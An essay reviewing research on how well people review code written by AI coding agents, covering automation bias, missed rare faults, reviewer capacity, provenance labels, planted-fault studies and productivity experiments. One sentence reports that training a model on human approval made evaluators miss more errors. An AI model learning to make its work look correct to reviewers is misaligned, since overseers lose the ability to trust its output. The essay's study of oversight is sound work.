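Lee and See's review draws on real accidents, such as that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed. It also draws on cases from paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Most of the experiments used simplified simulations, and some of their results count against trusting machines less as a solution. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4 percent of an automatic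 system's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they observe.

Another experiment put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to a supposed human operator, which was actually the same controller. Their trust was more closely related to whether they delegated when they thought the controller was a machine. This may be because people feel solely responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague. If that also holds for code, reviewers might read an agent's work more carefully than a colleague's.

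### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both and argues that they overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

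In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine for faults. They caught about four fifths of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but about a third when its reliability stayed constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the engine was their only job, people did it very well whether the system's reliability changed or not. So participants were able to spot the faults, but missed them because they were busy with other tasks.

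Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either, so telling people to "review carefully" is unlikely to be enough. Giving reviewers time free of other work may help more, since complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention.

Most code reviewers have their own programming to do, so the comparison holds in that respect. It is weaker in another, because people in the simulator could check the automatic system by glancing at a gauge, while a reviewer has to work out whether the code is right, which may take longer than writing it. Automation bias also strictly concerns aids that help someone judge the work, whereas a coding agent is the work's author. In code review, those aids are the test results, an AI reviewer's comments and the agent's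 own explanation. Following them can lead to both of the errors that Spinellis describes: accepting something wrong, such as a duplicated routine, and failing to notice that something is missing, such as a test.

The evidence on whether reviewers have become complacent about agents is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review in their sample of GitHub projects fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the same as for human changes. They contrast this with a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. The findings could both be right if more changes now get a review but reviewers give each one less attention.

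### Errors that seldom occur

As agents improve, faults become rarer, and rare things are easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those at airport security. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In the researchers' view, each correct "nothing there" leads people to give up a little sooner on the next image, until they stop before they would normally have found a target.

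Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced this result, then removed most of the effect by letting people correct their answers. Twenty people looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The ten who could not change an answer missed 10 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31 percent when one in fifty did. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed 4 percent and 10 percent under the same conditions. Many of the misses had apparently been slips of the finger, where people saw the tool a moment after answering "no".

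A group of ten people is too small to support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity does not affect errors in searches that people can correct. In a group that size, a real rise in errors from 4 to 10 percent could easily fail to reach statistical significance. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for the effect of rarity, including slower answers and a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also raised false alarms.

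Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that people search for less time and demand more evidence before reporting a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that people stop searching too early, at least for dynamic displays.

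Much of this may not apply to code. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per display and knew what a hammer looked like. Faults in a program have no standard appearance, and finding one may take several minutes of reasoning. Reading X-rays is a closer comparison, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and a large radiology study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Being able to correct an answer would also help a code reviewer less than it helped the participants with the extra key, because they realised their mistake at once, while a reviewer who has misunderstood the lending desk's rule will still misunderstand it a minute later. The results probably apply best to reviewers who approve a series of small changes in a few seconds each.

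The rarity of a particular kind of fault may matter more than the rarity of faults overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a game in which they had to spot illegal items. There were 78 such items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* explains. Players found those 30 items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. By analogy, a code reviewer might keep catching missing tests, which turn up every week, but overlook the kind of timing error that let two library clerks lose a fee. That seems a reasonable guess, but these experiments did not involve reading code.

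A team could plant known faults in its pull requests to keep reviewers alert and to measure what share of them reviewers catch. Bainbridge warned against a version of this, arguing that operators who see artificial failures will stop trusting the system. Reviewers might also start rejecting more sound changes, as the searchers' false alarms suggest.

### What a missed error costs

Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of faults as agents get better, the merged code won't necessarily get worse, because its quality also depends on how many faults the agents make. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

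Of 1,000 changes, 200 are defective. The reviewer catches 60 percent of those and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 800 sound ones. That leaves 80 defective and 720 sound changes, so the reviewer approves 800 in all, and one in ten of them is defective. Here is the same calculation with a less attentive reviewer, and then with a better author:

| Defective changes out of 1,000 | Detection rate | Changes approved | Defective changes among them | Defective share |
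|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 200 | 30% | 860 | 140 | 16% |
| 50 | 60% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 30% | 890 | 35 | 3.9% |

In general, if p is the share of submitted changes that are defective, d is the detection rate and r is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

```
defective share of approved changes = p(1 - d) / [p(1 - d) + (1 - p)(1 - r)]
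```

Halving the detection rate by itself always makes the approved code worse, but in this example the improvement in the author matters more. The approved code is much better with 50 defective changes and a 30 percent detection rate than it was with 200 defective changes and a 60 percent detection rate. Even a reviewer who caught no defects would approve 50 defective changes out of 905, or 5.5 percent. People who consider only how attentive reviewers are can therefore be wrong about whether the approved code got better or worse, because that also depends on how good the code was before review.

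However, agents also submit more changes. Suppose the better author submits 4,000 changes in the time the old one took to submit 1,000. At a 5 percent defect rate, 200 of them are defective, as before, and a reviewer who catches 30 percent of those lets 140 through. The defective share has fallen from 10 to 3.9 percent, but the program now receives 140 new faults, up from 80. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra changes are worth and how bad the faults are. The table does not account for severity, since it counts a misspelt label and a security hole as one defect each.

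Reviewers also look worse to authors as the code improves, because a larger share of their rejections are wrong. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60 percent of defective changes and 10 percent of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, the reviewer makes 200 rejections, of which 120 are justified. If only 50 are defective, the reviewer makes 125 rejections, of which 30 are justified. When about three quarters of rejections are wrong, authors may start to treat review as a nuisance, as operators do with an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

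All of these figures are based on a constant detection rate, but the rate probably varies with the kind of change. For example, in an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### How much a person can read

The table also assumes that the reviewer reads every change. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week for review and reads 400 lines an hour, while the team's agents produce 10,000 lines a week. The reviewer can read 3,200 lines, or 32 percent. Reading all 10,000 would require a pace of 1,250 lines an hour, about one line every three seconds.

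If the reviewer reads a random 32 percent of the lines and catches 60 percent of the faults in them, they catch about 19 percent of all the faults. That is lower than any rate in the table, even though this reviewer is as careful as the best one there. Choosing the riskiest lines would help if the reviewer can identify them.

The output and the working hours are invented, but the reading rate of 400 lines an hour is based on Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*. It recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour, and 400 is the middle of that range. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* that the advice came from a study of 50 developers at Cisco Systems, who carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months on a product with real customers. They used Code Collaborator, a code review tool that Smart Bear sold.

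The study is large, but it is a vendor's study of its own product. Mike Conley, in his blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, found that it read a bit like a sales pitch. In his own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* on AgileConnection, Cohen leaves out the statistical methods and experimental controls, admits that readers will find this disturbing, and refers them to a chapter of his book.

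A more basic problem is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Cohen reports that "defect density" fell sharply when a review covered more than about 200 lines, but defines it as the number of defects reviewers *found* per thousand lines. Reviewers may have missed more in large changes, or large changes may have had fewer defects per line, for instance because they included more routine code. Similarly, fast reviews would find fewer defects even if speed did no harm, because people read simple code faster and simple code has fewer defects.

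The 400 lines may also be too generous. According to a review of Cohen's book in Dr. Dobb's, reading rates at Cisco varied enormously, engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or fewer, and their effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour. Eight hours of review would then require eight separate sittings. The developers at Cisco were also reading code from colleagues, whom they could ask about it.

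Managing a team by this number would be a mistake, but it is more believable as a rough guide because the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact review rate. At Fagan's 150 lines an hour, the reviewer covers 12 percent of the week's output. At 500 lines an hour, the top of Smart Bear's range, the reviewer covers 40 percent.

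## Experiments on reviewers judging code they did not write

The calculations above used invented detection rates. To measure a real rate, researchers need code whose faults they already know, so they plant faults or collect known ones, then ask people who didn't write the code to judge it. They can also vary how complicated the code is or who reviewers are told wrote it.

### Complex code

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, had 385 participants review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. GitHub users can attach such revisions to pull request comments, and others can accept them with a single action. The researchers showed participants either simple or complex code and varied its provenance label, which tells the reviewer whether a person or a model wrote the code. Each participant saw only one combination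 of complexity and label.

Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either on its own or on how much complexity mattered.

Singh and colleagues call any acceptance of a wrong revision over-compliance, so the term covers missed errors as well as over-reliance. They expected complexity to strain and confuse reviewers, who would then fall back on rules of thumb and accept the revision. This would explain the result, but so would a failure to understand the code. Real reviewers can also send back code they can't follow, and a count of acceptances and rejections doesn't show how often these participants would have preferred that option.

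*Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, an experiment with 50 software developers conducted before language models wrote code, found that reviews were more effective for smaller changes. This supports Smart Bear's less reliable finding from Cisco. On this evidence, a team would probably gain more by having its agents simplify and split up their changes than by marking the changes as AI-written.

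### What reviewers do when they see a label

Two older and smaller laboratory studies, both summarised by Rahman and colleagues, did find that labels matter. In 2020, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students code changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded the students' eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted changes with the machine label less often, though the association was small. The machine was presented as an automatic repair tool, so the result may reflect the reputation of those tools rather than that of current coding agents.

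In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code Using IDE and Eye Tracking*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant. Students who knew that a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking, and they did better. But they were repairing the code, not deciding whether to approve it, so they already had a reason to look for faults.

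Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with seven years' experience on average, and showed each of them four Python files as pull requests. All the code came from two popular open-source projects, in versions old enough that people must have written it. Some segments had a header that attributed the code to "CodeForgeAI", a chatbot the researchers had made up, and gave the supposed date and prompt. The researchers rotated the headers so that each of the seven segments had one for some participants but not for others, which means the quality of the code can't explain any difference in how people read it.

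An eye tracker measured how long participants' eyes rested on each segment and how far they jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading.

Participants spent longer on code with a label, mainly when the code already took a while to read. The label made no meaningful difference for very short segments. It added about 5 seconds for six lines with nested conditions, which took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, for a more complex segment of 25 lines. The length of the jumps typically changed by only 2 or 3 pixels out of roughly 100.

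Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. This is debatable, because when people read every line twice, they take twice as long but their eyes still make jumps of the same length. Besides naming an author, the header contained a prompt, which 14 participants used in their review. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Part of the extra time may have come from having something like a specification to check against, which people who saw the same code without a label did not have. The editor also highlighted the header and the code below it, which draws attention whatever the header says.

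The experiment's main limitation is that it does not show whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in all four files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but they did not score whether participants found them, so there is no detection rate for code with or without a label. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Reviewers who looked 60 percent longer may have found more faults, or they may have spent the time trying to understand why a model would write such odd code.

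In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said the label hadn't changed what they looked for. The other 12 said it had. Those who trusted models more expected sound logic but untidy code, so they concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted models less concentrated on the logic.

### Over-reliance without a label effect

Singh and colleagues found that people accept as many wrong revisions from a human as from an AI. This result doesn't rule out that people rely on AI too much.

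If reviewers accept 60 percent of wrong revisions whether the code is labeled as human-written or AI-written, the label makes no difference, yet most of the faults get through. The reviewers may be trusting the code because it looks tidy and plausible, and it looks the same under either label. To detect this over-reliance, researchers would have to vary the code's appearance, for example by putting the same fault into a polished revision and a clumsy one.

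A label can also change many verdicts without changing the average. If it leads half the reviewers to accept 10 percentage points more of the wrong revisions and the other half to accept 10 points fewer, the average stays the same. The interviews by Khojah and colleagues make this plausible, since the same words led some people to check the logic and others to check the style.

An experiment with 385 participants can still miss a moderate effect. Suppose half of them judged a wrong revision and were split evenly between the two labels, with about 96 people per label. If around half of each group accepted the revision, the margin of error on the difference between the labels would be about 14 percentage points in either direction. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect a 10-point increase in wrong approvals caused by a label. "No statistically supported effect" therefore does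 not rule out an effect that a company would care about.

Participants in a short experiment also have no history with the supposed author. In the flight simulator, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes of steady reliability. A reviewer who has approved two hundred good changes from the same agent has had much longer to become complacent, and an experiment with a single revision can't reproduce that. Labels may also work differently in teams where agents write nearly everything, since reviewers can't use a label that appears on almost every change to decide which ones need more time.

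Extra caution does not always mean better judgement. The students in the 2020 experiment accepted fewer changes when they thought a machine had written them. If those changes were as good as the rest, the students relied too little on the machine.

### How many planted faults people catch

Some recent experiments do measure detection, although none of them reproduces ordinary code review.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of whom were professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true, for example that a late fee is never negative. Some researchers hope that people can review a model's assertions instead of its whole program, much as they might review a specification. Each participant judged about ten assertions,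 most written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, each shown next to a function they could assume was correct. Half the assertions were wrong.

The programmers recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. If one assertion in ten were wrong before review, the formula for the defective share of approved changes shows that, at these rates, 7.1 percent of the approved assertions would be wrong. The reviewers would also have rejected more than a quarter of the correct assertions.

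The widest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion required the result to keep repeats from the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion would fail because it required two 1s. Only 10 percent of the programmers who judged this assertion noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92 percent of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

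Programmers performed worse on the wrong assertions than on the right ones. The wrong assertions were slightly more complex, but the researchers found in a statistical analysis that this did not account for the poorer performance.

The researchers also added English comments to some of the assertions, but overall the comments did not make people's judgements more accurate. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than with an exact comment, and they were more confident than with no comment at all. This matters for pull requests, where the agent often writes the description.

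Ten other programmers thought aloud while they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an input that would break it. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. These numbers are small, but they fit a tester's habit of trying a book that is exactly three days late. Looking for a counterexample takes time. In the main experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

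Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test the comments and noticed the gap between right and wrong assertions only during the analysis, so the gap still needs to be confirmed by an experiment designed to measure it. Real reviewers also rarely face work in which half the items are wrong. If faults in code are easier to miss when they are rare, as targets are in some visual searches, the detection rate in such an experiment may be higher than in real review.

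Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people on whole functions. Their 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, and in two of the tasks the agent delivered code with a defect that the project's automatic checks didn't catch. Participants could read and edit the code and run it on their own inputs. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39 percent). They may have noticed a problem in more of them, because a participant could find signs of a defect without managing to fix it.

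These participants had asked the agent for the code, which gave them an advantage over someone who receives a stranger's pull request. They had also read a list of requirements, though the researchers had written it. But most rated themselves intermediate programmers. The seven who considered themselves advanced fixed 57 percent of the defects, and the six who considered themselves beginners fixed 17 percent. Among the programmers who judged assertions, experience made no detectable difference.

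The average of 39 percent also depends heavily on the choice of defects. Participants fixed 8 percent of them in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. Different defects could easily have produced a detection rate of 20 or 60 percent, so 39 percent is not a general detection rate for human reviewers.

Participants' confidence varied less. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. A team that asks reviewers which approvals they feel unsure about would therefore miss most of the bad ones.

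Time was a better sign of whether participants had recognised the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code. Eye movements, including how far the eyes jumped, did not reliably separate the two groups. This is another reason not to dismiss the extra seconds that Khojah's practitioners spent on labelled code, even though their eyes moved across it as usual.

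*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 917 students in an introductory programming course in Auckland. The researchers intercepted programs that GPT-4o-mini had written for the students. If a program was correct, their system asked the model for five faulty variants and gave the student the first that ran but failed the tests. Students were more likely to edit the code directly when repairing these planted bugs than when repairing bugs caused by their own unclear prompts, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed.

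That is encouraging about the students' ability to fix bugs, but they didn't have to discover that anything was wrong. They saw the failing tests, and their instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes. The system also never planted a bug that passed all the tests, which is the kind a team most needs a human reviewer to find.

Faults that researchers plant in code may be easier to notice than faults a model makes itself. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval raised evaluators' error rate on programming tasks.

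### Short snippets and missing tests

All of this code was short. The participants who judged assertions each assessed one line, shown next to a short function. The files that Khojah's practitioners read were about 77 lines long, and the researchers had removed the parts that depended on other files. Participants had up to ten minutes for each file. Someone who used all of that time would have read about 460 lines an hour, near the top of the range that Smart Bear recommends.

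Everything relevant in these experiments fit on one screen, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch faults that depend on the rest of the program, such as a duplicated routine. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of faults in a change that covers dozens of files, since complexity reduced detection even in much smaller changes, but the 39 and 49 percent figures are not estimates for changes that large.

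Participants also had no colleague to question and no backlog of their own work. Some practitioners in Khojah's study said they review changes less thoroughly when they come from people they know or from senior colleagues. If so, reviewers in an experiment read an anonymous human author's code more closely than they would read many real colleagues' code, so reviewing model-written code "as carefully as human code" is a stricter standard in the laboratory than at work.

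Khojah and colleagues left out tests because they wanted to study how people understand code rather than how they run tests. But the effect of a label may be on how much reviewers rely on tests. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), which they cite, Bertram, Hong and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. One of Khojah's participants, an engineer with eight years' experience, described glancing at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depending on the test cases. Without tests, this engineer had only the code to depend on, and may have read it more carefully than usual.

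Tests could help or hinder detection. A reviewer who can add a case and run it may find a fault they would have missed by reading, but one who sees every test pass may stop reading. Most of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* got past people who had seen the checks succeed, but no group judged the same defects without those checks. The passing checks may have reassured them, or the defects may have been hard to find. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group a faulty change with passing tests and another the same change without tests, then compare the approval rates.

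## Experiments on programmers checking code they asked for

Most experiments on programmers checking code they asked for compare the finished work of programmers with and without an assistant. This is closer to ordinary programming than judging code with planted faults, but if the assisted programmers hand in worse code, the cause could be either the model's code or their checking of it.

### Two security experiments

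Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, small programming tasks in which a common mistake leaves a security hole. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and the other 14 could not. Both groups could search the web. The table shows the share of each group that gave a secure answer.

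| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The file task shows how programmers can miss a fault even when they know exactly what they asked for. The function had to refuse any file outside a folder called `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant for this, received code that checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, and accepted it. But `/safedir/../passwords` also begins that way, and the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads outside. A programmer who tests the function with one permitted file and one file from another folder will see it work both times. Participants who got the task right tended to know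 this trick already or find it on the web, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less.

Participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did in every task. Among those with the assistant, participants who gave insecure answers trusted it more. On the file task, they rated their trust at 4.0, while those who gave secure answers rated it at 1.5. Distrust may have made people check the code, or people who knew about security may have both distrusted the assistant and written better code.

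The evidence for the security effect itself is weaker than its reputation suggests. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so one person's result changes the group's percentage by about 7 points. When Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and security training, the difference across all tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They applied a stricter threshold to individual tasks because they were testing several, and the difference on each task failed to meet it.

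In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect, if any. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language that makes it easy to misuse the computer's memory. Half received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then read all the programs together, without knowing which group each came from, and recorded every security flaw.

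Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 10 percent in severe flaws per line of code in the assisted group, a tolerance they chose before testing. They ruled this out for all functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the basic tests narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). On average, the assisted group had up to 22 percent fewer severe flaws per line. People often misquote the 10 percent tolerance as a measured increase in flaws.

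That advantage holds per line of code but not per function. Among functions that compiled, the assisted group had 2.21 severe flaws per function and the unassisted group 2.09. These small, opposite differences are about what one would expect if the assistant had little effect.

The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their C task. Most of their other tasks depended on a decision, such as which encryption library to use, and the assistant could choose wrongly for participants who didn't know there was a choice to make. In the shopping-list program, most of the danger came from forgetting routine checks, which people did with or without the assistant. The flaw rate was already high, at two per function, so a bad suggestion had less room to make the code worse.

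Sandoval and colleagues also traced each flaw in the assisted group's code to its origin. The participants had written 60 percent of the code and introduced 63 percent of the flaws, so their code and the model's had flaws at about the same rate. One flaw was storing the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which fails if the program later reuses that memory. For 17 of 24 assisted participants whose programs contained this flaw, it first appeared in a suggestion from the model. One of them received 69 suggestions containing it, accepted five, and handed in a program with four instances.

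The researchers also had the model write complete programs by itself, retrying only when a function failed to compile, and examined five of these for flaws. They contained 2.02 severe flaws per compiling function, compared with 2.21 in the assisted group. Five programs are too few to show which is better, and people wrote most of the assisted group's code, but the comparison shows no sign that having a student in charge made the code safer.

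The insecure suggestions in both experiments reflect the quality of the models used, and the figures are probably out of date. The problem remains, though, since Blain and Noiseux's solver found over a thousand flaws in programs by newer models. The misplaced confidence, a finding about people, has held up better. In the 2026 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants worked with a coding agent, and those who missed a defect were usually still confident in the solution. If models keep improving, however, the same confidence will be justified more often, even in people who haven't checked the code.

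### Experienced developers in their own projects

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied 16 open-source developers. The developers had worked on the projects in the experiment for an average of five years, and they supplied 246 real tasks from those projects. They therefore had reason to care what happened to the code, whereas students working on invented tasks have little. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When allowed to use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude models of early 2025.

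Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. On the tasks with AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. The 19 extra minutes are a net figure, because developers also spent less time writing code and searching for information. The 11 minutes therefore don't show that review caused more than half of the slowdown. The 9 percent also leaves out some checking, such as running the model's code to see whether it works, because testing and debugging had a separate label.

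These developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the code generations in Cursor. All of them said they had to modify the model's code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the solution by hand. Three quarters said they read every line the model wrote, but their answers may be unreliable, since they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

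The high rejection rate doesn't measure how often developers caught bad code, because nobody judged the rejected code independently and some of it may have been good. Becker and colleagues thought the changes that developers eventually submitted were of similar quality with and without AI. After coworkers reviewed these changes, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on further work if they had used AI and 9 minutes if they hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that people who know a project well can maintain its standards while using a fairly unreliable model, if they are willing to spend the time.

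The developers often knew things that were not written down anywhere. One described a line that had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and the model had no access to that information. Someone new to the project might have accepted the model's version and finished faster. Consistent with this, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, a result that Becker and colleagues regard as moderate evidence.

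### What METR has found since

The 19 percent slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR no longer considers it current. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

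METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so the true speedup is likely larger than measured. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

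Later figures from METR are larger but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated a median threefold increase in their speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the volume of code that Anthropic merges to estimate that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, which also assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, one of the things review is supposed to check.

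None of these updates shows how much time people now spend checking. Code from better models should need fewer corrections, which would lower the 9 percent, but a developer who runs several agents has more code to check and less of their own to write, which would raise it. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on how well people can estimate what would have happened without the tool. A team that wants to know whether checking takes more time than AI saves will have to measure it.

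### Understanding the code afterwards

People who ask for code may have to explain or repair it later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people understood code they had just produced with an assistant.

In one experiment, 52 programmers used Trio, a Python library that was new to them, for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for many downloads. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All of them had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

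Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without. The gap is probably slightly smaller, because the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and its chart puts the unassisted group at about 65 percent. Anthropic also describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Participants without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers did worse with it when the library was new to them.

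Everyone who had the assistant completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The assisted group was only about two minutes faster on average, which was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned from their own mistakes. The typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, for example starting an operation and never waiting for its result. Someone who has found that mistake in their own code will probably recognise it in an agent's. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from access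 to the assistant.

Watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the assisted participants by how they had worked:

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
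| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people at the top of the table also let the assistant write their code, but then made sure they understood it. They took only about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But two people are too few to justify recommending this approach, and participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers, and those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were lost. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

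Unlike the students in the security experiment, these participants seem to have noticed what they were missing. Those with the assistant reported learning less, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the library. They had little reason to pay attention to it, because they received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible. Programmers who expect to maintain the code might try harder, or might be under even more pressure to hurry.

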